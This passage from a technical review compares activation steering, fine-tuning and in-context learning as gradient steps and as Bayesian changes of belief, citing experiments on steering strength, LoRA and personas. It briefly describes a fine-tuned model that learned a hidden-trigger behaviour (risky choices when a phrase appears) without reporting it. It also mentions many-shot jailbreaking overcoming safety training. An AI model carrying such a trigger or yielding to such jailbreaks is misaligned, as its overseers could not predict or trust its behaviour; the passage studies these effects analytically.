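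The loss also has no minimum. Suppose there is one pair, with the undesired activation fixed at 0 and the desired one starting at 1. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.25 moves the desired activation to 1.5, then to 2.25, and so on without limit. The loss doesn't include the model's answers either. Sharma and Trivedi appear to have chosen it because it gives the familiar recipe. Such a loss always exists, because any vector $u$ is a gradient step on the loss $-u\cdot v$, just as Dherin and colleagues could write any sequence of weight changes as gradient descent.

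A more natural loss comes from Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*. They ask which vector $v$ best moves undesired activations $h_i^-$ onto desired ones $h_i^+$:

$$L(v) = \frac1N\sum_i\lVert h_i^+ - (h_i^- + v)\rVert^2.$$

The minimum is exactly the difference of means. Starting from $v=0$, one gradient step with a learning rate of ½ reaches this minimum, and further steps change nothing. This loss at least describes what people want from steering. But the average is the best fit however scattered the differences are, as with the thought vector of Mazzawi and colleagues, so the result holds whether or not the vector changes the model's behaviour.

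Im and Li also relate the recipe to a standard training loss. Consider a classifier that tries to tell desired activations from undesired ones by the sign of $w\cdot h$. If $w$ starts at zero and there are equally many of each kind, the first gradient step on the cross-entropy loss gives

$$w = \frac{\eta}{4}\,(\mu_+ - \mu_-),$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the two averages. A difference of means is thus the first step in training this classifier, up to scale. Later steps can change the direction.

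The difference of means doesn't seem to owe its success at steering to being a step towards a good classifier. If it did, a fully trained classifier should steer at least as well. Im and Li trained one for 1,000 steps and compared the two methods on seven behaviours in a Llama chat model. The difference of means did better on all seven, with an average accuracy of 75% against the classifier's 57%.

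Under both of Im and Li's losses, the difference of means is a gradient step, but it updates a vector or classifier outside the language model. Neither loss makes it a gradient step on the model's own prediction loss, which fine-tuning reduces.

### Fine-tuning that adds almost the same vector everywhere

The whole weight update from real training sometimes reduces to adding a vector, although a single gradient step on a weight matrix need not. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found this in models that generalize surprisingly far from their fine-tuning data. For example, a model trained only on the distances and compass directions between "City 12345" and other cities may be able to name the city. A model trained to choose risky options that are never labeled risky may describe itself as risk-seeking.

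They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on such tasks with LoRA, in one version changing only one matrix in one layer. They then recorded the vector that the update added at each of 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The absolute cosine similarity between these vectors was almost always close to 1. In practice, the update pushed along one line by varying amounts, although it could have added a different direction for each token.

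Wang and colleagues then took that direction from the update, gave it a fixed length and added it as an ordinary steering vector. It often produced the same kind of generalization, though less reliably than the update itself. Vectors they trained directly matched or outperformed LoRA on every task except one involving a hidden trigger. For the tasks with code names, they added the vector only at the code name's tokens.

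For "City 12345", a naive steering vector is the activation for the real city's name minus the activation for the code name. This vector also worked in early layers, but the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity to it. Vectors trained on the same task from different random seeds also had fairly low similarity to one another. Several different vectors can therefore have much the same effect, so a low similarity between a steering vector and a gradient step doesn't rule out that they do the same thing.

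The task with the hidden trigger required the model to make risky choices when a certain phrase was present and safe ones otherwise. A fixed vector added to the last token achieved almost perfect accuracy on new prompts of the same kind, even though the vector was the same with or without the trigger. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vector changes what the last token attends to, so that it picks up the trigger phrase if there is one. When they restored the original attention queries in all layers, the effect disappeared. Neither the vector nor LoRA taught the model to report that it had a trigger, so the model learned the behaviour without the wider generalization.

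### Reinforcement learning in image models

Meral, Oktay and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of weight updates with fixed vectors in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026). They studied eight public image and video generators that others had improved by reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its outputs. They froze each original model, added fixed vectors to the output of every block, and fitted the vectors so that the steered model's predictions matched the improved model's. The vectors varied with the block and the stage of generation, but were the same for every prompt.

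On the six image models, these vectors recovered between 90.0% and 96.3% of the improvement. They also recovered 89.8% of it on one video model and exceeded it on the other. Simply averaging the activation changes did much worse, as the results for three versions of the image model SD3.5-M show:

| What the training rewarded | Recovered by averaged changes (%) | Recovered by fitted vectors (%) |
|---|---|---|
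| Images that people prefer | 61.0 | 90.8 |
| Correctly written text | 21.5 | 94.4 |
| Correct combinations of objects | 12.2 | 95.9 |

For written text, the useful direction was almost entirely different from the average. The fitted vectors kept 96% of their gain after the part along the averaged vectors was removed. The average comes closest to the improved model's activations, but a different vector can come closer to its output because later layers process the shift nonlinearly. A fixed vector may therefore still work where an averaged one does poorly, as with the analogies of Kunda and colleagues.

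Meral and colleagues also ran the reinforcement learning with only the vectors trainable, starting from zero. This is gradient-based training on biases, so the equivalence with steering is exact. It improved both rewards they tried slightly more than the original weight training did.

A fixed vector can help an image model write whatever words a prompt requests because attention combines the vector with the prompt. If a vector shifts all the text tokens' keys by $\delta$, an image token with attention query $q$ and key dimension $d$ changes the share $m$ of its attention that goes to the text according to

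$$\frac{m'}{1-m'} = \frac{m}{1-m}\,e^{\,q\cdot\delta/\sqrt d}.$$

Suppose two image tokens each place 20% of their attention on the text. If the exponential is 4 for the first token and 1 for the second, the first token's attention to the text rises to 50% while the second's stays at 20%. Meral and colleagues tested this route by having the image tokens attend to the text's original keys and values, and only 20.5% of the gain in written text remained.

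The vectors were less successful at replacing supervised fine-tuning that taught a model to draw a new person or object. For six fictional people, they recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in likeness, while a LoRA update with the same number of parameters recovered more. Meral and colleagues conclude that this kind of reinforcement learning mainly steers a model towards what it can already compute. Their results come from image and video generators, but the pattern resembles the distinction between recognizing a familiar task and learning a new one.

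### Steering strength compared with a learning rate

Raising the steering strength $\alpha$ corresponds to taking one larger bias step rather than more steps. In the one-weight regression example, two steps with a learning rate of 0.2 give 9, and further steps approach 12. A single step with a learning rate of 0.4 gives 12, and one with 0.8 gives 24. Gradient descent recalculates the error after each step, but adding a steering vector involves no such correction, so too large a strength overshoots.

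Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out what happens as the strength of a difference-of-means vector grows. They analysed a simplified language model that has learned its training data perfectly. For small $\alpha$, its cross-entropy on that data changes by

$$\Delta \text{CE}(\alpha) \approx \tfrac12\,c\,\alpha^2,$$

where $c$ can't be negative. By contrast, a small gradient step changes the loss it targets by about $-\eta\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$, which is negative and proportional to the learning rate. The steering formula has no such linear term because the slope of the training loss is already zero in a perfectly trained model. So a steering vector can't act as a useful gradient step on the loss that trained the model. Any improvement must be on something else, such as how often a chosen concept appears.

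Real models haven't learned their data perfectly, but experiments on eleven language models found a similar curve. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text rose as $\alpha$ moved away from 0 in either direction. The probability that the desired concept appeared usually rose along an S-shaped curve as $\alpha$ increased.

In the theory, the probability of most words rises to a peak and then falls as the steering strength $\alpha$ increases, and words outside the target concept peak earlier than words within it. A moderate $\alpha$ can therefore favour many relevant words, while a very large $\alpha$ concentrates the probability on a few.

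When the steering strength $\alpha$ is extremely large, the output no longer depends on the prompt. The layers rescale their inputs, so once $\alpha v$ is much larger than the original activation, only the direction of $v$ remains. A very large weight update $\Delta W$ would usually behave differently, because the direction of $\Delta Wx$ can vary with the query.

The strength at which a word's probability peaks also depends on the prompt, so no single value of $\alpha$ is best for all prompts.

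### Vectors that depend on the input

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, keep the direction of the vector fixed and let its strength vary with the activation:

$$h \to h + (c\cdot h + c_0)\,d.$$

Here $d$ is the steering direction, and each layer has its own learned vector $c$ and number $c_0$. Multiplying out gives $h + d\,c^\top h + c_0d$, which adds a rank-one matrix times $h$ and a fixed vector to the activation $h$. A gradient step on a single example has the same form. It changes the output along $g_1$ by an amount that depends on the dot product of $x_1$ with the query. A step on several examples can involve several directions at each layer, while this method uses only one.

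Hsu and colleagues got each direction $d$ from a classifier that detects the relevant concept, using up to 200 labelled prompts. They then trained $c$ and $c_0$ on ten prompts with the desired responses. Accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B averaged 86.5% over 11 tasks, compared with 65.1% for the same directions at a fixed strength. Accuracy also rose by 8 to 14 points on three Llama models.

The gains depended on the task. Averaged over the four models, accuracy rose from 42% to 76% on step-by-step mathematics and from 43% to 65% on translation. For positive sentiment, it was 86% with a fixed strength and 87.5% with a varying one. For ornate vocabulary, the fixed strength did slightly better. A fixed vector seems adequate for changing tone throughout a text, but less so when different parts need different changes. In one demonstration, the varying version made one field of a structured response more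 positive and another more negative.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of input dependence, because the fixed version used one strength for all layers while the varying version learned separate values for each layer. The added training also produced much of the improvement that people usually attribute to the direction. With a random direction at each layer, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was 32% at a fixed strength and 72% with learned, varying strengths.

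*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* also trains small networks that compute the added vector from the activation. When these networks were placed at the output of each block, they came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, on average, while training 0.04% as many parameters. The location matters because changing the feed-forward network's input can't reproduce every change to its final weight matrix. The feed-forward network also accounts for only 40% to 70% of the size of a block's output, so steering that network alone misses part of what fine-tuning changes.

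Even these adapters can't match every weight update. Suppose a block outputs $x+F(x)$, where $F(x)$ is $x$ for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. The block then maps −1 to −1 and 1 to 2. Rescaling $F$ by fine-tuning can change the result for 1 but not for −1, while steering that multiplies the block's output by a constant changes both results in the same proportion. Removing $F$ by fine-tuning and doubling the output by steering would map −1 to −2 and keep 1 at 2, which neither method can do alone. In experiments, training both together beat either method alone by up to 3.8%, as long as a constraint kept them from learning the same change. With adapters like these, steering and fine-tuning both train matrices, and differ mainly in where the matrices are placed in the model.

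## Prompts and steering as changes in belief

Prompting and steering can also be explained in Bayesian terms, without gradients. In this account, a language model learns many tasks and styles in pre-training, and both methods change how much weight each one gets in its predictions. A demonstration is evidence for a task, while a steering vector changes the task's probability before any evidence. "Belief" in this literature means such a probability, which researchers infer from the model's outputs.

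### Demonstrations as evidence

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) bases its explanation on the structure of ordinary documents. A short biography tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model predicts the next word better if it can infer that it is reading a biography. The prompt "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was" isn't a natural document, but it has the same pattern, so the same inference leads the model to predict "Polish".

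Xie and colleagues call the hidden property of a document its concept. A model that has learned the distribution of its training text predicts by averaging over concepts:

$$p(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_c p(\text{answer}\mid c,\text{prompt})\;p(c\mid\text{prompt}).$$

If there are only two concepts, $c$ and $c'$, Bayes' rule for a prompt $x$ takes a simple form in log-odds:

$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)}=\log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')}+\log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}.$$

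The first term on the right is the prior, and the second is the evidence. Suppose $c$ has a prior probability of 1%, and each demonstration is four times as likely under $c$ as under $c'$. Each demonstration then adds $\log 4$, or about 1.39, to the log-odds. Over five demonstrations, the probability of $c$ rises from 1% to 4%, 14%, 39%, 72% and 91%. Most of this rise comes from the third and fourth demonstrations, although all five add the same amount to the log-odds.

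Xie and colleagues proved that, under several assumptions, the model's most probable answer is correct when the prompt has enough demonstrations. The model must have learned its training distribution exactly, and the concept behind the prompt must be among those in training. Each demonstration must also provide more information about the concept than the model loses through the unnatural jumps between demonstrations, such as the one from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Both the inputs and the labels provide this information, which fits Min and colleagues' finding that models often do well with random labels.

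To test the theory, Xie and colleagues trained small networks on artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations. In-context learning failed when the training text had only one concept or when the prompts came from concepts absent from training. LSTMs did better than transformers, reaching 96% in one setting where a 16-layer transformer reached 85%. LSTMs have no attention layers, so in-context learning on this task can't depend on constructions like that of von Oswald and colleagues.

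*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the theorem describes an ideal predictor for a particular kind of artificial text and doesn't cover arbitrary prompts in natural language. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether language models behave similarly.

### Steering as a change of prior

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues add steering to the log-odds formula. They assume that a model represents a concept $c$ by a direction $d$ in its activations, that directions for different concepts are nearly perpendicular, and that the log-odds of $c$ are a linear function of the activation, $w\cdot h$ plus a constant. Steering with strength $m$ then gives

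$$w\cdot(h+m\,d)=w\cdot h+m\,(w\cdot d).$$

The log-odds rise by $m$ times a fixed number, whatever the prompt contains. In the numerical example, a vector that adds 2.77 to the log-odds would have the same effect as two demonstrations. Bigelow and colleagues describe this shift as a change of prior because it doesn't depend on the evidence.

An ideal Bayesian predictor would gain the same amount of evidence from each equally informative demonstration. In language models, however, later demonstrations tend to add less than earlier ones, so the evidence term grows as a power of the number of demonstrations $N$. The full model is

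$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)}=a\,m+b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

It has four fitted parameters:

- $a$ is the effect of one unit of steering.
- $b$ is the log-odds with no steering and no demonstrations.
- $\gamma$ sets the weight of the evidence.
- $\alpha$ determines how quickly further demonstrations lose value. (It is unrelated to the steering strength, which is $m$ here.)

Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of demonstrations at which the two concepts are equally probable:

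$$N^*(m)=\left(-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

For example, when $a=3$, $b=-6$, $\gamma=1.5$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the crossover without steering comes at 16 demonstrations. Steering with strength 1 lowers it to 4, and steering with strength −1 raises it to 36. With 16 demonstrations in the prompt, going from strength −1 to strength 1 raises the probability of the concept from 5% to 95%.

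### The fit to language models

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five sets of 1,000 personality questions, one each on psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. For each question, the model had to answer whether a statement was something it would say. In each set, the answer that matched the persona was "Yes" for half of the statements and "No" for the other half. The demonstrations were earlier exchanges in which the assistant answered as the persona would.

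They steered with difference-of-means vectors, added at the one layer where steering worked best. They fitted the formula across 25 prompt lengths, from 0 to 128 demonstrations, and 29 steering strengths, which gave 725 combinations for each model and dataset. For each combination, they averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 random prompts.

To check the predictions, they repeatedly left out two or three neighbouring strengths, fitted the four parameters to the rest and predicted the missing values. The average correlations with the models' actual behaviour were:

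| Model | Probability of the persona's answer | Crossover point |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The correlation for probabilities was also 0.98 for Llama-3.1-70B, which adopted the personas after fewer demonstrations. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that models already tend to express, such as an interest in science.

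As the formula predicts, behaviour changed abruptly near the crossover. A few more demonstrations or slightly stronger steering could turn a rare answer into the usual one. Bigelow and colleagues connect this to many-shot jailbreaking, in which a long series of harmful examples in a prompt overcomes a model's safety training. They suggest that predicting the crossover could help developers anticipate such changes.

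### What a good fit establishes

The formula is a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, with $m$ and $N^{1-\alpha}$ as its inputs. It can be fitted without assuming anything about beliefs, so the fit doesn't show that a language model stores a prior, computes likelihoods and combines them. The fit also doesn't show that steering changes the prior, since a fixed piece of extra evidence would add the same constant. Bigelow and colleagues leave open how models carry out the inference.

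Non-Bayesian models can also produce an S-shaped response to steering. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive one for a simplified language model from its training data and output softmax, without assuming that the model has beliefs. In their model, a steering vector changes each word's score by a fixed amount per unit of strength, so the log-odds between any two words change in proportion to the strength.

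The persona results are less automatic. A vector that only made "Yes" more probable would match the persona at most about half the time, because "No" is the matching answer for the other half of the statements. Later layers must therefore combine the vector with the content of each statement. The effects of steering and demonstrations also add up neatly over hundreds of combinations, which was far from guaranteed. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that the two methods act on something in common.

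Two methods can still have additive effects on the output without acting through the same vector. In an exploratory test, Bigelow and colleagues computed steering vectors from prompts that already contained demonstrations. A single demonstration sharply changed the vector's direction, which should not have happened if demonstrations simply moved the activation further along the concept's direction. When scaled to equal length, the new vectors also steered less well than those computed without demonstrations, a result the researchers could not explain.

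The assumption that the directions are nearly perpendicular is also doubtful. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that steering towards sadness also changed a model's belief in anger. The formula for a single pair of concepts can still fit in that case, but one could not adjust each concept separately.

### Very strong steering

The formula holds only for moderate steering. Bigelow and colleagues tried 33 strengths between −10 and 10 but left some out of the fit. At the extremes, the probability of the persona's answer went to 50%, even when the prompt contained many demonstrations. It should have gone to 0% or 100% according to the formula.

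A likely reason is that extremely strong steering makes the output independent of the prompt, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues found. A model that gives the same answer to every question will match the persona on half of them. The strength at which the formula broke down varied between datasets and was highest for narcissism in Llama-3.1-8B.

*Why Steering Works* measures how the log-odds of the desired concept change as steering strength increases. The change is roughly linear for small strengths, then the curve bends and finally flattens. Xu and colleagues model this by multiplying the linear effect by a factor that shrinks as steering pushes activations away from the region they normally occupy. Their formula explains more than 95% of the variation in most settings. The close fit is less impressive given that the formula has nine adjustable parameters for a single curve, whereas Bigelow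 and colleagues use four for a whole grid of strengths and prompt lengths.

Xu and colleagues found the same three stages when they scaled up LoRA updates and other changes to the weights. Small amounts of fine-tuning, like steering, therefore produce a nearly constant shift in log-odds.

### One computation described at two levels

The Bayesian and gradient-descent accounts can both be true. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished what a system computes from the procedure it uses, and Akyürek and colleagues apply this distinction to in-context learning. Bayes' rule gives the best prediction for a given prior, and gradient descent is one procedure that might compute that prediction.

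Linear regression shows how they can fit together. If the hidden weights have a standard normal prior and the labels have normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the average of the weights given the demonstrations is the ridge regression solution

$$w=(X^\top X+\sigma^2I)^{-1}X^\top y.$$

With $\sigma^2=1$, this gives $w=15/6=2.5$ for the earlier prompt, "1 → 3, 2 → 6, 4 →", and the answer is 10 rather than 12 because the prior favours small weights. Gradient descent reaches the same answer if the loss includes a matching penalty on large weights. With a learning rate of 0.2 and a starting weight of zero, its answer is 6 after one step, then 8.4, then 9.36, and it approaches 10. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes gradient descent as an iterative approximation to the Bayesian prediction when computation is limited.

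*Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) proves that transformers can approximate the Bayesian prediction for this problem. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) describes a hypothesis that links the accounts more closely, in which small transformers approximate Bayesian inference by gradient descent and larger ones approximate it better because they can take more steps. But Newton's method also reaches the ridge solution, so a network that makes Bayesian predictions need not be using gradient descent.

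Gradient descent can even produce a formula much like that of Bigelow and colleagues. Take a yes-or-no classifier whose log-odds are a linear function of its input $x$. One gradient step on the summed logistic loss changes the log-odds for a query by

$$\eta\sum_{i=1}^N(y_i-p_i)\,(x_i\cdot x+1),$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and $p_i$ is the classifier's initial probability of yes. Each demonstration adds a term, and a separate step on the bias adds a constant. If the classifier instead takes one step per demonstration, the terms shrink as its predictions improve, so later demonstrations count for less. The simplest Bayesian model has no such discount, which is why Bigelow and colleagues needed the parameter $\alpha$. Their curves therefore don't favour Bayesian inference over gradient descent.

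The Bayesian description is more helpful when a prompt could belong to different task families. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports that a transformer trained on both linear and nonlinear regression problems closely matched a Bayesian predictor that weighed the two families. After three or four demonstrations, the transformer did almost as well as a predictor given the right family from the start. Gradient descent on a single linear model wouldn't do this, though it might if the model had features for both families.

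### How many tasks the training included

The two accounts make different predictions when training has covered only a limited set of tasks. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on regression prompts whose hidden weight vectors came from a fixed list of $M$ vectors. The best predictor for such training data assumes that every prompt uses a vector from the list. It averages the listed vectors, with weights

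$$p_i\;\propto\;\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\big(y_j-w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\big)^2\Big).$$

Suppose the list contains only $y=x$ and $y=3x$, and a prompt follows the new rule $y=2.5x$, with demonstrations 1 → 2.5 and 2 → 5. If $\sigma^2=1$, this predictor puts over 99% of the weight on $y=3x$ and predicts 11.9 for the query 4, but the correct answer is 10. More demonstrations move its prediction closer to 12. Ridge regression predicts 8.3 from the same two demonstrations and approaches 10 as the prompt gets longer. Gradient descent on the demonstrations would also approach 10 with enough steps, because it doesn't use the list.

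Raventós and colleagues found both kinds of behaviour in the same architecture, using eight-dimensional inputs and up to 16 demonstrations. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the predictor that uses the list of those tasks, and it did poorly on new ones. As the number of training tasks grew, it came to resemble ridge regression.

The effect of further training also reversed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More training on the same tasks moved the transformer towards using the list below this threshold and towards ridge regression above it, even though using the list would still have given a lower training loss. The threshold only roughly doubled each time the number of dimensions doubled, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially.

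Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian because it isn't optimal for the tasks in training. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, reply that ridge regression is also Bayesian, but with a prior that covers all possible tasks. They describe training as a gradual choice between the two predictors. The simpler, general predictor has the advantage at first, but the one that memorizes the training tasks can overtake it later because it fits the training data better. More tasks take more information to store, which delays the change.

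This theory, with three fitted parameters, closely predicted how transformers behaved at different stages of training and with different numbers of tasks. In linear regression, it explained an average of 97% of the variation in their predictions. In an experiment with balls drawn from urns, networks kept moving slowly towards memorization even with many tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues take this as evidence against a threshold beyond which memorization never returns, though Raventós and colleagues had studied regression rather than urns.

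These results show that gradient descent on the demonstrations can't fully explain in-context learning in networks trained on few tasks, because those networks rely on the list of training tasks. Networks trained on more tasks than the threshold might still use gradient descent, but Raventós and colleagues compared only predictions, so they can't tell whether the networks do.

### Order and unfamiliar tasks

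If demonstrations are independent given the task, Bayes' rule multiplies their likelihoods, so their order makes no difference. Order also makes no difference to gradient descent on the average loss. But the order of demonstrations does affect real language models, which is evidence against the simplest version of both accounts.

Xie and colleagues partly explain order effects, since the unnatural jumps between demonstrations mean that the demonstrations aren't independent under the training distribution. Accuracy in their small transformers varied by 10 to 40 percentage points between orders of the same four demonstrations, but they didn't check whether an exact Bayesian predictor would vary as much. Bigelow and colleagues' formula contains only the number of demonstrations, and they averaged over random prompts before fitting it, which removed any order effects from the data.

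Another test uses the martingale property. If a Bayesian predictor generates further examples from its own predictions and learns from them, its prediction shouldn't change on average. According to *AutoElicit* (2024), Falck and colleagues (2024) found that language models violate this property, and concluded that their in-context learning isn't Bayesian. A model could still follow Bayes' rule approximately, which would be enough for a Bayesian account to fit its average behaviour.

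For tasks unlike any in training, the Bayesian account's prediction depends on the prior it assumes. A predictor limited to known concepts should fail, as the networks of Xie and colleagues did, but one with a broad prior can succeed. Wurgaft and colleagues accept that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions. This flexibility is a weakness unless researchers fix the prior in advance, because they could choose one to fit either result. The gradient-descent account has a similar problem, since success on a new task depends on which features the network has learned.

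Reversed labels offer a sharper test. In the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, the evidence grows without limit if $\alpha$ is below 1, so enough consistent demonstrations should overcome any prior. A fixed number of small gradient steps could fail to do so, and Kossen and colleagues found that models stopped improving on reversed labels. In a related test, Bigelow and colleagues permuted the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" for financial news. The model needed many more demonstrations than for the personas, but the formula still predicted its behaviour with a correlation of 0.96. The two studies used different models and tasks, so their disagreement may not reflect how models learn from prompts in general.
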